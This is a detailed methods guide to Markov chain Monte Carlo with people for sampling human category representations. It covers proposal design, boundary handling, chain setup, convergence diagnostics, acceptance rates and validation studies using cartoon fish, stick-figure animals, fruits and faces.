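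The mixture didn't fully work. Acceptance rates were between 2.5% and 15%, and not every chain reached every group of fruits. Peterson, Suchow and colleagues, who worked with an image generator in *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018), used a simpler mixture of two normal distributions. In their face experiment, half the proposals had a standard deviation of 0.25 and half had one of 2.

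The usual advice is to keep the proposal method the same throughout, but changing it during burn-in is harmless because the researcher discards those samples. León-Villagrá and colleagues did this with the children. Two thirds of the early proposals were big jumps, which moved the chains quickly towards plausible fruit before the computer switched to the 80/10/10 mixture.

### Step 4: Handle the edges

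When the current item is close to the edge of the space, some proposals fall outside it. Truncating the proposal distribution, so that draws come only from the part inside the space, prevents this but breaks detailed balance.

Suppose head length runs from 1 to 10, and the computer proposes one step up or down with equal probability. If the participant finds all ten lengths equally giraffe-like, they accept half of all proposals, and each length should make up a tenth of the samples. With truncation, the computer can't propose a length below 1, so it always proposes 2 when the chain is at 1, but it proposes 1 only half the time when the chain is at 2. A hundred visits to each would therefore produce 50 moves from 1 to 2 and only 25 moves back. The moves balance only if the chain spends half as much time at 1 as at 2. The same happens at 10, so the shortest and longest heads each appear half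 as often as the other lengths.

If proposals are truncated to the parameter space, the chain samples in proportion to p(x) × Z(x), where Z(x) is the share of the untruncated proposal distribution at x that lies inside the space. With normal proposals and a single parameter, Z is 1/2 at the edge of the range and 84% one standard deviation inside it. At a corner of a six-parameter space, Z is 1/64.

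Automatic rejection avoids this bias. When the chain is at 1 and the computer draws 0, it rejects the proposal without showing it to anyone and counts length 1 once more. The computer now proposes 2 from 1 only half the time, so a hundred visits each to lengths 1 and 2 produce 25 moves in each direction. This treats everything outside the space as having probability zero. The computer has to count the repeat, because redrawing until a proposal lands inside the space, without counting the failures, is the same as truncation.

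Automatic rejections take none of the participant's time. In the stick-figure experiment, participants saw 999 pairs for each animal, but the chains had an average of 1,553 samples.

Another solution is to wrap the space, so that a proposal past one end re-enters at the other. Peterson and colleagues did this in a space where each parameter ran from −1 to 1, so a proposal of −1.2 became 0.8. Wrapping preserves symmetry because the computer proposes 10 from 1 as often as 1 from 10. It suits circular parameters such as hue, where red is at both ends of the scale. For head length, wrapping can pair the longest head with the shortest, which will often waste a trial.

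### Step 5: Set up the chains

A single chain can get stuck unnoticed, so researchers usually run at least three for each category and check whether they end up in the same place. The check is more convincing if the chains start far apart. For the stick figures, Sanborn and colleagues chose three starting points equally far from each other, with every parameter set 20% of the way in from the top or bottom of its range. They used the same three for every animal, so the starting points could not explain differences between giraffes and dogs.

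It is best to interleave trials from different chains, preferably mixing categories. Otherwise participants keep seeing nearly the same item and may grow attached to it or tired of it. Sanborn and colleagues found that a fixed tendency to stay with the current item slows the chain but leaves its stationary distribution unchanged, while a tendency to pick the new item spreads the samples out.

The computer should also choose at random which item appears on the left. If the current item were always on the left, a participant who favored the left-hand key would be favoring the current item.

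The number of trials depends mainly on the burn-in, the time a chain takes to settle. Chains of fish heights took about 20 trials to settle, so 80 trials per chain were enough. Most of the stick-figure chains needed about 250 samples to settle, out of an average of 518. The fruit chains had 667 trials each, and Sanborn and colleagues thought even this was too few to explore the whole distribution.

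### Step 6: Decide who works on each chain

If one person does all the trials in a chain, the samples describe that person, so this is the right design for studying how individuals differ. Yan and colleagues, for example, wanted to predict how each of 55 people would read ambiguous faces, so they gave each participant their own chains and used a gatekeeper to screen the proposals and save trials. The drawback is that this design takes a long time. The stick-figure and fruit experiments each took five to seven and a half hours per person.

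The alternative is an across-participant chain, or linked MCMCP, in which each person starts from the item the previous person chose last. *Uncovering Category Representations with Linked MCMC with people* (León-Villagrá, Otsubo and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs using the fruits. A full set of trials had nine chains, three each for apples, oranges and grapes, with 667 trials per chain. Eight people each completed a full set, which took about three hours. Another 123 people produced eight more sets in 15-minute sessions, with about 15 people to a set.

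The linked chains agreed with each other better than the one-person chains did, and they took no longer to burn in. After allowing for the similarity between consecutive samples, a typical chain in either design was worth only about 11 independent samples per parameter. When 40 other people rated fruits from both designs, the ratings were nearly the same. This shows that the individual samples were equally good, but not that the distributions had the same shape. The distributions for grapes did differ: in one shape parameter, the one-person chains had several peaks, while the linked chains had a single peak at round grapes.

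Linking chains across participants hides differences between people. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) states the assumption behind linking, that all participants share the same distribution. If their distributions differ, what the chain converges to is a separate question.

A careless participant also does more damage in a linked chain, because the next person starts from their last choice. Hsu and colleagues included 40 catch trials with an obvious answer and passed a chain on only if the participant got at least 27 right, which someone guessing would do about 2% of the time. The program should save the state of every chain before each session, so that a bad session can be discarded. When an image failed to load, Peterson and colleagues discarded that person's data and had someone new continue from the saved state.

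These designs differ widely in how much they ask of each participant:

| Study | People per chain | Trials per person | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanborn and colleagues, fruits | 1 | 6,003 | 5 to 7.5 hours, with a similarity task |
| Yan and colleagues, facial expressions | 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 hours, with a second task |
| Hsu and colleagues, moral words | 1 | 412 | 25 minutes |
| Hsu and colleagues, faces | 10 | 452 | 25 minutes |
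| León-Villagrá and colleagues, fruits with adults | about 15 | about 393 | 15 minutes |
| León-Villagrá and colleagues, fruits with children | about 50 | up to 108 | about 8 minutes |
| Peterson and colleagues, generated faces | 50 | 64 | 5 minutes |

### Software and a worked plan

Researchers can start from existing code. Dallinger, an open-source platform for online experiments, has an MCMCP demo that replicates the stick-figure experiment. Hsu and colleagues have posted example code for fixed sets of items, along with their face images, on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research materials.

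The following plan is only an illustration. It assumes a space like the one used for the fruits, with three shape parameters, three color parameters (hue, saturation and lightness) and three categories.

- **Question:** "Which is a better example of an apple?", and the same for the other two categories.
- **Proposals:** the 80/10/10 mixture, with 7% steps. Hue wraps around, and the program automatically rejects proposals outside the range of any other parameter.
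- **Chains:** three per category, nine in all, interleaved, with sides chosen at random.
- **Starting points:** each parameter is low (20% of the way up its range) or high (80%). The first chain starts with all six low, the second with the first four high, and the third with the first two and last two high. Any two starting points then differ in exactly four parameters.
- **Trials:** 700 per chain, which makes 6,300 for a full set. The plan calls for eight sets.

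In the comparison by León-Villagrá and colleagues, a trial took about 1.8 seconds in the long sessions and 2.3 seconds in the short ones. At those speeds, with time for instructions and pay of $15 an hour, the two designs compare as follows:

| | One person per set | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 112, plus about 12 replacements |
| Trials per person | 6,300, over several sessions | 450 (50 per chain) |
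| Time per person | 3.5 hours | 20 minutes |
| Total time | 28 hours | 41 hours |
| Total pay | $420 | $620 |

Linking takes more time here because every new person needs instructions and works more slowly, but 20-minute sessions are much easier to fill. Either design would collect 16,800 choices per category. By the same comparison, these would be worth only about 200 independent samples, which is enough to estimate an average apple well but not to learn much detail about rare kinds.

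A pilot with four people doing 20-minute sessions would add about $20. If they accept far fewer than 20% of the proposals they see, the steps are probably too large. If samples pile up at one end of a parameter, its range is too narrow.

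## Checking the chains and reading the samples

No check can prove that a chain has reached its stationary distribution. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call this "an essentially unsolved problem" even for computers, which can run a chain for millions of steps. Each check can reveal only particular failures, so it is best to use several. A sensible order is to find the end of the burn-in, then estimate how much information the remaining samples carry, then look at how often participants accepted proposals.

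### Finding the end of the burn-in

With a single parameter, the researcher can check convergence by waiting for the chains to cross. In the experiments on fish heights, Sanborn and colleagues started three chains at about 2.6, 4.2 and 5.8 cm and required each one to cross another. Chains that have converged must cross eventually, because each visits all the probable heights. But two chains can also cross before either has converged, so this is only a minimum requirement. In the second fish experiment, Sanborn and colleagues excluded the eight of 50 participants who failed it, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would with everyone included.

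The stick figures have nine parameters, so whether the chains cross is weak evidence of convergence. The researchers projected each participant's samples onto the plane that best separated the four animals, then removed samples from the start of each chain until the chains looked alike. This gave a burn-in of 250 samples. The visual check can miss differences between chains in directions outside that plane.

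The usual formal statistic is R-hat, written R̂. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, describe it as the standard deviation of all the chains' samples together, divided by the typical standard deviation within one chain. For long chains, it is approximately

R̂ = √(1 + V/W),

where W is the average variance within a chain and V is the variance of the chains' averages. Suppose neck length has a standard deviation of 1 within each of three chains. If the chains' averages are 4, 5 and 6, then V is 1 and R̂ is 1.41. If the averages are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, R̂ is 1.005. The standard version first cuts every chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a chain that is still travelling disagrees with itself.

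Researchers long accepted any R̂ below 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues found that R̂ can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge, and they recommend a limit of 1.01 and at least four chains.

MCMCP experiments have not come close to that limit. When León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the fruit experiment with adults, R̂ averaged 1.34 for the linked chains and 1.89 for the one-person chains, even though they chose the burn-in that minimized it. They used a multivariate version, which gives higher values than a check on one parameter because it is based on the combination of parameters on which the chains differ most, but 1.89 is still poor. In *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect*, Yan, Chater and colleagues (2024) consider the basic method too slow to converge to be practical for studying individuals. In the study with children, León-Villagrá and colleagues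 preregistered a limit of 1.5 for ending the burn-in. Over the next 1,500 samples, R̂ averaged 1.12 for five-year-olds and 1.26 for seven-year-olds.

R̂ can also miss chains that have the same centre but different spreads, because it compares averages. In one simulation by Vehtari and colleagues, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, and R̂ stayed well below 1.1. In MCMCP, linked chains could differ in this way if the people in one set chose more consistently than those in another. The remedy is to calculate R̂ again using each sample's distance from the overall median instead of the sample itself.

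A fixed set of photographs has no parameters to average, so Hsu and colleagues compared chains of season pictures by counting the colors in each chain's images and measuring how far apart the counts were. Chains for the same season grew more alike over time and were usually closer to each other than to chains for other seasons. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two winter chains could both be whiter than any summer chain and still contain quite different images of winter.

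### How many independent samples a chain is worth

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would estimate a quantity, such as the mean neck length, as precisely as the chain does. It depends on how strongly samples correlate with later ones. If the correlation between neighbors is ρ, and it falls to ρ² two steps apart, ρ³ three steps apart and so on, then the variance of the chain's mean is larger than that of N independent samples by a factor of

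1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …) = (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

The effective sample size is N divided by this factor. With ρ = 0.95, the factor is 1.95/0.05 = 39, so 1,000 samples give about as much information about the mean as 26 independent ones. The standard error of the mean is about a fifth of a standard deviation, six times the value from treating the samples as independent.

A correlation of 0.95 is not unusually high for MCMCP. In the repeated fruit experiment, the chains that were each equivalent to only about 11 independent samples had about 800 samples each after burn-in. If their correlations fell off as just described, ρ was about 0.97.

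Vehtari and colleagues recommend an effective sample size of at least 400 across all chains. At 11 effective samples per chain, that would take 36 chains of 667 trials, or about 24,000 choices for a single fruit. Meeting their R̂ limit of 1.01 with four chains also takes about 400 independent samples. Even converged chains have slightly different averages by chance, and R̂ only falls to 1.01 when each half-chain is worth about 50 independent samples. MCMCP researchers therefore have to accept looser standards, and should draw only conclusions that a few dozen independent samples can support.

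Estimating the tails of a distribution takes far more data than estimating its mean. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), participants made 100 choices about how strongly two variables were related. The researchers took the mean of each chain as the person's belief and the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile as their uncertainty. With 100 samples, only two or three lie beyond each of those percentiles, and they may all be repeats of a single item.

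The effective sample size can also be badly wrong if it is calculated from only one chain. A chain that never leaves the red apples may move quickly among them and appear to have an effective sample size in the hundreds, although it contains no information about green ones. Vehtari and colleagues therefore calculate the effective sample size from all the chains together. When the chains are on separate peaks, the result is close to the number of peaks they have found.

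### What acceptance rate to aim for

The usual target of 20% to 40% comes from work on the Metropolis rule, but participants are supposed to follow the Barker rule, which accepts less often. Agrawal, Vats and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Scaling of MCMC Beyond Metropolis*, worked out the most efficient rates for both, assuming normal proposals:

| Number of parameters | Metropolis rule | Barker rule |
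|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 27% |
| Very many | 23% | 16% |

In an example with ten parameters, the best acceptance rate under the Barker rule was about 18%. This is lower than the best rate under the Metropolis rule because the Barker rule rejects many good proposals anyway, so slightly larger steps work better. When both rules are tuned to their best rates, the Barker rule is 72% as efficient as the Metropolis rule.

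The upper end of the usually recommended range of acceptance rates is therefore a bad target for MCMCP. According to the formulas of Agrawal and colleagues, a chain with many parameters that accepts 40% of proposals keeps about 85% of its best efficiency under the Metropolis rule, but only about 40% under the Barker rule. A Barker chain that accepts 20% keeps almost all of its best efficiency.

| Experiment | Parameters | Proposals accepted |
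|---|---|---|
| Sanborn and colleagues, fish, first experiment | 1 | 33–35% |
| Sanborn and colleagues, fish, second experiment | 1 | 38–45% |
| Sanborn and colleagues, stick figures | 9 | 14–31% |
| Sanborn and colleagues, fruits | 6 | 2.5–15% |
| León-Villagrá and colleagues, fruits with adults | 6 | 9–17% |
| León-Villagrá and colleagues, fruits with seven-year-olds | 6 | 23–27% |
| León-Villagrá and colleagues, fruits with five-year-olds | 6 | 33–42% |

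By this standard, the fish proposals were too narrow and the stick-figure proposals were about right. Most of the adults' acceptance rates for fruit were close to the best rate under the Barker rule, though León-Villagrá and colleagues described them as relatively low. Those chains may still have worked poorly, because the theory behind that best rate assumes a smooth distribution without separate peaks, and a fifth of the fruit proposals were large jumps that participants mostly turned down.

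There are two acceptance rates to calculate. The rate over all proposals, including those the computer rejected automatically, shows how well the chain moves. The rate over the proposals that participants saw shows how they chose. For apples in the linked design, these rates were 13% and 19%.

### Why a rate near 50% is ambiguous

Under the Barker rule, the average acceptance rate of a settled chain cannot exceed 50%. To see why, take any two items x and y, and consider only the trials on which one is current and the other is the proposal. Let s be p(x) / (p(x) + p(y)). Because proposals are symmetric, x is the current item on a share s of these trials, and the participant then accepts y with probability 1 − s. On the other trials, y is current and the participant accepts x with probability s. The overall rate for the pair is

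s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s).

This rate is at most 50%, reached when s is one half. For the long-necked and medium-necked giraffes, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, s is two thirds and the rate is 44%. Since no pair can exceed 50%, neither can the average over all pairs. The same limit holds for any choice sharpness γ, because γ only replaces p with p^γ.

The 57% target in *Optimal design of the Barker proposal and other locally-balanced Metropolis-Hastings algorithms* (2022) applies to a different algorithm that shares Barker's name, and an MCMCP chain could not reach it.

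A rate near 50% needs a second check because it can come from either small steps or random clicking. León-Villagrá and colleagues required adults in the linked design to stay below 42%. Someone guessing throughout a typical session of 393 trials would fall below that limit less than once in a thousand times. But the same limit would have excluded many participants in the second fish experiment, who had learned the fish well and were choosing between similar heights.

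R̂ doesn't detect random clicking, because chains produced by random clicking wander over the whole space and agree with each other very well. León-Villagrá and colleagues excluded 21 five-year-olds for clicking at random, but the remaining five-year-olds still had higher acceptance rates than the seven-year-olds, lower R̂, and fruit distributions with more than twice the variance. They suggest that younger children may have broader ideas of fruit or may choose more noisily. Noisier choices would produce all three results.

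Catch trials with an obvious answer, like those Hsu and colleagues used, can distinguish the two cases. Researchers can also check the choices they have already recorded. A participant who is paying attention accepts large jumps much less often than small steps, while someone guessing accepts both equally often.

### Isolated peaks: the fruit experiment

Sanborn and colleagues designed their fruit experiment to test two theories of how people represent categories. In prototype theories, people compare new items with one typical member, so the category distribution should have a single peak. In exemplar theories, they compare new items with all the members they remember, which allows several peaks. Finding separate peaks for red and green apples would count against a simple prototype theory.

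The theories are about similarity as people perceive it, and a distribution can have two peaks in the software's parameters but only one in perceived similarity. So eight participants first picked the five most similar fruits for each of 90 fruits. A neural network learned from these answers to map the six parameters to a space where similar fruits are close together. Color dominated this space for most participants, but shape mattered most for one.

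The same people then made the choices for the chains, which had not mixed even after Sanborn and colleagues discarded the first half of each. For the participant whose chains they plotted, each cluster of fruits seemed to contain samples from at least two chains, but not always from all three. Simulations showed that three unconverged chains could produce about as many clusters from a category with only one peak, so the experiment left open whether the clusters were separate peaks, as they appeared to be.

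Isolated peaks are easy to spot when the chains end up on different ones, because R̂ is then high. But if all the chains end up on the same peak, every check will look fine even though the samples miss the rest of the category. If a category has two equal peaks and each chain settles on one at random, all the chains will miss the same half of the category a quarter of the time with three chains, and an eighth of the time with four.

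Sanborn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, borrowing a technique that runs several chains at different "temperatures" and occasionally swaps items between them. A hot chain samples a flattened version of the distribution, so it crosses the gaps between peaks more easily. To make a chain hotter, experimenters would have to get people to choose less consistently, perhaps by changing the instructions or the rewards.

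### Categories that drift

MCMCP assumes that the participant's idea of the category stays the same. In a pilot for the first fish experiment, participants did all their training before the choices began. One participant's chains converged as expected and then moved up and down together. If this wasn't chance, the person's idea of the fish was changing, perhaps because the test fish were influencing it. The pooled samples would then mix several ideas and look too spread out.

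In the main experiments, Sanborn and colleagues alternated blocks of 60 choices with blocks of 60 training trials, and drift did not appear. Such training is not possible for familiar categories like giraffes, which people learned about long before the experiment. The researchers expect these categories to drift too if a person's idea of them is fragile, and drift is much harder to see when there are many parameters.

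Comparing the first half of each chain with the second half may reveal drift that comparing the chains with each other would miss, because the chains all drift together. This is another reason to use the split version of R̂. Comparing the spread of the two halves can also show whether participants became more consistent with practice.

### Favoring the old item or the new one

Sanborn and colleagues model a bias towards the old or the new item by supposing that on a fraction η of trials the participant ignores the category altogether. On those trials, they pick the proposal with probability β. The chance of accepting y when the current item is x becomes

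a(y|x) = ηβ + (1 − η) × p(y) / (p(y) + p(x)).

If β is 0, the participant always keeps the old item on biased trials, which multiplies every acceptance probability by 1 − η. Moves in both directions become rarer in equal proportion, so detailed balance still holds and the chain converges to the same distribution, but more slowly. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, a participant who is biased on half the trials raises the correlation to 0.975, and 1,000 samples are then equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The acceptance rate also halves, but narrowing the proposals to raise it would be a mistake, because the bias slows the chain equally at every step size and so leaves the best step size unchanged.

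If β is 1, the participant always takes the new item on biased trials, and the chain converges to a different distribution. Suppose there are only two items, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and each trial offers the one that isn't current. If half the choices are biased, the chance of moving from the better item to the worse is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the chance of moving back is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6 of its time on the better item, rather than 0.8.

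| Bias | Time at the better item | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 32% |
| Half of choices favor the old item | 80% | 16% |
| A tenth of choices favor the new item | 75% | 42% |
| Half of choices favor the new item | 60% | 72% |

An acceptance rate clearly above 50% after burn-in is a sign of attraction to the new item, since the Barker rule can't produce it. Milder attraction leaves the rate below 50% but can still be detected, because a participant with this bias accepts even very poor proposals at least a fraction ηβ of the time. The acceptance rate for the largest jumps therefore gives an upper limit on the bias.

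Sanborn and colleagues had no formula for how attraction to the new item affects the results in general. In a simulation with two bell-shaped peaks and half the choices biased in this way, the peaks stayed roughly in place but became wider. They consider this fairly harmless because researchers usually can't interpret the spread literally anyway. Their reasoning is sound for a study of what a typical giraffe looks like, but not for a claim that one kind of apple is four times as typical as another.

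### Summarizing the samples

The simplest summary is the mean of the samples after burn-in. Dependence between these samples makes the mean less precise but doesn't bias it, so there is no need to discard any of them. However, the mean can describe an item that nobody would choose. If half the apples are red (hue 0°) and half are green (120°), the average hue is yellow (60°). Hue also needs a circular mean, because the ordinary average of two reds at 350° and 10° is 180°, a blue-green.

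A density estimate shows more of the distribution's shape. The usual method takes one parameter at a time, places a small bell curve on every sample, and adds the curves up. Curves that are too wide merge real peaks, while curves that are too narrow create a false peak wherever a participant happened to keep the same figure for 30 trials. Sanborn and colleagues used a width that works best for normal distributions, so their estimates may smooth over separate peaks.

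If there seem to be several peaks, the researcher can fit a mixture, which treats the samples as coming from several bell-shaped clusters. Standard criteria for choosing the number of clusters weigh the improvement in fit against the number of samples. If the researcher counts 1,000 dependent samples as 1,000 independent ones, these criteria will tend to give too many clusters.

The same error is even more serious in a t-test. Suppose two people's giraffes differ in mean neck length by a fifth of a standard deviation, and each person gave 1,000 samples. Treating all the samples as independent gives a t-value of about 4.5, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference. If each chain is worth only 26 independent samples, the t-value is about 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference. Another option is to keep only samples far enough apart to be nearly independent. With a correlation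 of 0.95, this means keeping about every 60th sample, or 17 out of 1,000.

Even a correct effective sample size supports claims only about those two people. For a claim about people in general, the sample size is the number of participants. Sanborn and colleagues tested the fish results on one mean and one standard deviation per person. Hsu and colleagues similarly counted each person as a single observation in one of their tests on the moral words. In a linked design, each set of chains is the independent unit, so the 123 adults in the linked fruit experiment provided only eight observations.

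### Storing every choice

The program should save a row for every proposal, including those the computer rejected automatically. Each row should include the current item, the proposal, the choice, the chain, the participant, the kind of proposal, the side of the screen and the response time.

Saving only the changes would lose the repeats, which count as samples. In the chain of three giraffe figures, the long, medium and short necks would then make up 40%, 38% and 22% of the record instead of 60%, 30% and 10%.

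The rejected proposals are also needed to calculate acceptance rates and to check whether participants were guessing or favoring the new item. Full records can be useful years later, too. Before repeating the fruit experiment, León-Villagrá and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and found signs that participants had wanted rounder fruits than the software could draw, so they extended the range of the circles' radius.

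## Tests on trained and natural categories

Different chains can produce similar samples that still don't match what participants have in mind. Checking this directly requires a category whose distribution is already known, and the simplest way to get one is to teach it to participants. The distributions of natural categories such as giraffes aren't known, so researchers have tested those samples by asking other people to judge them or by using them to predict answers in a second task.

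### Fish from a farm

Sanborn and colleagues taught people to tell apart two kinds of cartoon fish that differed only in height. "Ocean" fish were equally likely to have any height from about 2.6 to 5.8 cm. The heights of "fish farm" fish followed a normal distribution with a mean of 4.19 cm and a standard deviation of 0.39 cm. The instructions explained this difference by saying that ocean fish fend for themselves and come in every size, while farm fish all get the same amount of food. On each training trial, participants saw one fish, said where it came from and learned whether they were right.

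After 120 training trials, the MCMCP choices began. Each choice showed two fish, the chain's current item and the proposal, and the participant was asked to pick the one from the farm. Neither fish was drawn from the trained distribution. Each participant made 240 of these choices across three chains, with more training in between, and then classified 60 single fish without feedback. The session took 35 minutes.

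For all three wordings of the question, neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the samples differed significantly from the trained value. The largest discrepancy was for "Which fish came from the fish farm?", where the standard deviation was, if anything, too small (p = 0.17). With 12 people per wording, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if it is about 0.9 times the standard deviation between people. The published test for the "more likely" wording has nine degrees of freedom, which implies ten people, not 12.

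The second fish experiment, which Sanborn and Griffiths first reported in 2007, tested whether changing the training changes the samples. Four groups learned farm fish with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 0.13 or 0.31 cm. Of the 50 people who took part, the researchers excluded one who didn't finish, one whose chains hit the edge of the range and eight whose chains never crossed. This left 40 people, with 9 to 11 in each group.

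The means of the samples followed the training closely (t = 7.36 for the difference between the high and low groups). The evidence on spread is much weaker. People who had learned the more variable fish produced more variable samples, but the difference (t = 2.01) is significant at the usual 5% level only because the test was one-tailed. The samples also tended to be more spread out than the fish people had learned.

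Sanborn and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the extra spread. People may see or remember heights imprecisely, which blurs the category, or they may choose less consistently than probability matching predicts, with a γ below 1. The two effects would differ between narrow and broad categories. The table shows the spread each would produce with, for example, a blur of 0.2 cm or a γ of 0.5.

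| Trained standard deviation | Samples with a blur of 0.2 cm | Samples with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 cm | 0.24 cm | 0.18 cm |
| 0.31 cm | 0.37 cm | 0.44 cm |
| 0.39 cm | 0.44 cm | 0.55 cm |

Blur nearly doubles the narrowest spread but adds only 12% to the broadest, while a low γ widens all three by 41%. The researchers favor blur because the first experiment recovered its spread of 0.39 cm about correctly. That seems reasonable, although the comparison is between different people. MCMCP can't recover detail finer than participants can see and remember, and one standard deviation of the narrowest category was only about 3% of the fish's height. This was 0.13 cm, the smallest step in height the screen could draw.

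The researchers also tested the samples against the final 60 classifications. They used each person's samples to estimate their farm distribution, then predicted "farm" or "ocean" for each fish, whichever was more probable. The predictions matched 69% of answers in the first experiment and 75% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the two kinds of fish overlap, someone who had learned both distributions perfectly but chose each answer in proportion to its probability would agree with perfect predictions on only about 75% of trials in the first experiment and 84% in the second, whereas someone who always chose the more probable answer would agree on every trial.

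The fish experiments are a favorable case for the method because the Bayesian argument for the ratio rule depends on a flat alternative distribution g, which the ocean fish provided by design. Participants did not learn two bell-shaped categories side by side, which would have been closer to natural categories. The obvious alternative to a giraffe is another animal, so the method could work for the fish and still fail for giraffes.

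### Stick-figure animals

Eight people took part in the stick-figure experiment. In each of four sessions, they made 999 choices about one animal: giraffe, horse, cat or dog. The figures turned slowly on the screen so that no viewpoint would favor one animal. In a fifth session, participants saw 1,000 random figures one at a time and classified each as one of the four animals.

The average of each person's samples tended to look like the right animal. The samples also showed which features set the animals apart. Neck length and neck angle distinguished giraffes, and horses had the longest heads. Cats had the longest tails, the shortest heads and the narrowest stance.

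To measure overlap, Sanborn and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each person's samples for each animal and marked the region that should contain 95% of them. On average, the cat region contained 14% of the dog samples, but the dog region contained only 3.7% of the cat samples. Giraffes overlapped somewhat with horses and hardly at all with cats or dogs.

Each animal filled only 0.002% to 0.006% of the space. That would mean little if the space were far larger than necessary, so the researchers also measured the smallest box that would hold everyone's samples for all four animals. The box took up 99% of the space, but this is a weak check because a single extreme sample on each side is enough to make the box this large.

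Stronger evidence comes from 80 people who had not taken part in the experiment. For each animal, they saw two average figures and chose the better example. One was the average of the MCMCP samples, and the other was the average of the figures that participants had labeled as that animal in the fifth session.

| Animal | Raters who preferred the MCMCP average |
|---|---|
| Giraffe | 99% |
| Horse | 73% |
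| Dog | 69% |
| Cat | 25% |

The method did better on three animals and clearly worse on cats, a result Sanborn and colleagues don't explain. The average cat may have been a poor example of a cat even though the individual samples were good. They noticed signs of more than one peak in the distribution of tail angles for several of the animals, and averaging raised tails with lowered ones gives a tail that few cats have. Having raters judge individual samples as well as averages could have tested this guess.

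The comparison also varies both the method and the range of possible figures. The random figures came from the narrow parameter ranges of an earlier study, while the chains could move through a space about 3,800 times larger. Some of the giraffes' advantage may come from the longer necks available to the chains. But drawing the random figures from the larger space would hardly have been fairer to classification, because almost none would have looked like any of the four animals.

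The researchers also used the normal distributions they had fitted to the samples to predict the names that participants gave in the fifth session. The predictions were right on 32% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. With 8,000 answers, chance can't explain the difference, but the predictions were still poor.

Their explanation is that few MCMCP samples fell in the narrow region from which the random figures came, so the predictions relied on the far tails of the fitted distributions. The fits may also have been poor. A normal distribution in nine dimensions has nine means and 45 variances and covariances. If these chains yielded no more independent samples than the later fruit chains, about 11 each, then three chains supplied at most about 33 independent samples to estimate 54 parameters.

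### What naming can and cannot reveal

The fifth session also illustrates why classification data can't locate the centre of a category. Two people with different ideas of a giraffe can give identical answers on every naming trial even when only one parameter varies, such as neck length, and the problem is worse when several do.

Suppose giraffes and horses are equally common and have normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each parameter varies and which ones vary together. Measure every figure from the midpoint between the two categories, so that the centre of the giraffes is μ and the centre of the horses is −μ. The log odds that figure x is a giraffe are then

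2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The answers depend on μ and Σ only through the vector w = Σ⁻¹μ. Someone with any other covariance matrix Σ′ and centre μ′ = Σ′w would give each answer with the same probability.

For example, suppose neck length and tail length vary independently. Anna's giraffes have a variance of 1 on both and a centre at (1, 1). Ben's have a variance of 4 for necks and 1 for tails, and a centre at (4, 1). The log odds are twice the sum of neck length and tail length for both people, so they would name every figure the same way, even though Ben's typical giraffe has a neck four times as far from the midpoint as Anna's and a tail of the same length. Sanborn and colleagues prove a result of this kind in an appendix. With nine parameters, perfect naming data would determine the nine numbers in w, leaving 45 of the 54 numbers undetermined.

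Averaging the figures that people call giraffes doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which figures the researcher showed. In the earlier example with one parameter, the giraffes' centre is at 1 and the horses' is at −1, each with variance 1. If the researcher shows neck lengths spread evenly from −3 to 3, the average of those called giraffes is about 1.4. If they run from −10 to 10, the average is about 5, even though the participant's idea of a giraffe is the same.

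MCMCP samples don't depend on the researcher's choice of figures in this way, as long as the space is wide enough and the chains converge. They can also predict naming answers, but only with added assumptions about how common each category is and how people decide. Naming is the better task when only the border between two categories matters. Sanborn and colleagues point to studies that used it to estimate category borders for images of up to 10,000 pixels, and accept that MCMCP would be impractical for such images.

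### Happy, sad and angry faces

McDuff (2010), in *A Human-Markov Chain Monte Carlo Method For Investigating Facial Expression Categorization*, applied the method to a cartoon face with four adjustable features: the inner and outer ends of the eyebrows, the corners of the lips and the gap between the lips. In a preliminary test, four people each labeled 40 random faces. They used each of the labels "surprised", "disgusted" and "fearful" for less than 5% of faces, probably because the cartoon couldn't widen its eyes or wrinkle its nose. The main experiment therefore covered only happy, sad and angry faces.

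Four people took part in the experiment on happy, sad and angry faces. Each had one chain per emotion, with the three chains interleaved. Three people judged 750 pairs in total and the fourth judged 350, which took 30 to 60 minutes. They accepted 36.5% of proposals on average. The position of the lip corners distinguished happy faces from the other two, and the outer eyebrows distinguished angry ones. No single feature distinguished sad faces from both of the others.

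McDuff then used the samples to predict how people would label 750 random faces as happy, sad or angry. The predictions were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 32% for the predictions about stick figures. The faces may have been easier to predict because they have four parameters, where stick figures have nine, and because the random faces came from the same parameter ranges as the chains.

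But the average faces were no more realistic than those from labeling. McDuff expected MCMCP to have an advantage only in larger spaces. In a small space where most faces show some recognizable emotion, showing random faces wastes few trials.

Parts of the design make the distributions hard to trust. All the chains started in the lowest fifth of every range, and each person had only one chain per emotion, so there was no way to check whether chains from distant starting points would converge. When a proposal fell outside the range, the computer drew another without counting the current face again. This is equivalent to truncating the proposal distribution, and it makes a chain undercount faces near the edges. Even so, the samples clustered near the limits for the inner eyebrows and the lip corners.

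The wording may explain this. Participants chose the "more happy" face, and a bigger smile usually looks happier, so they would have had little reason to choose an ordinary smile over a bigger one. One person's happy chain also had an acceptance rate of 53%, above the 50% maximum expected under the Barker rule once a chain has settled. With only 231 trials, this could be chance, but the person could also have been favoring new faces.

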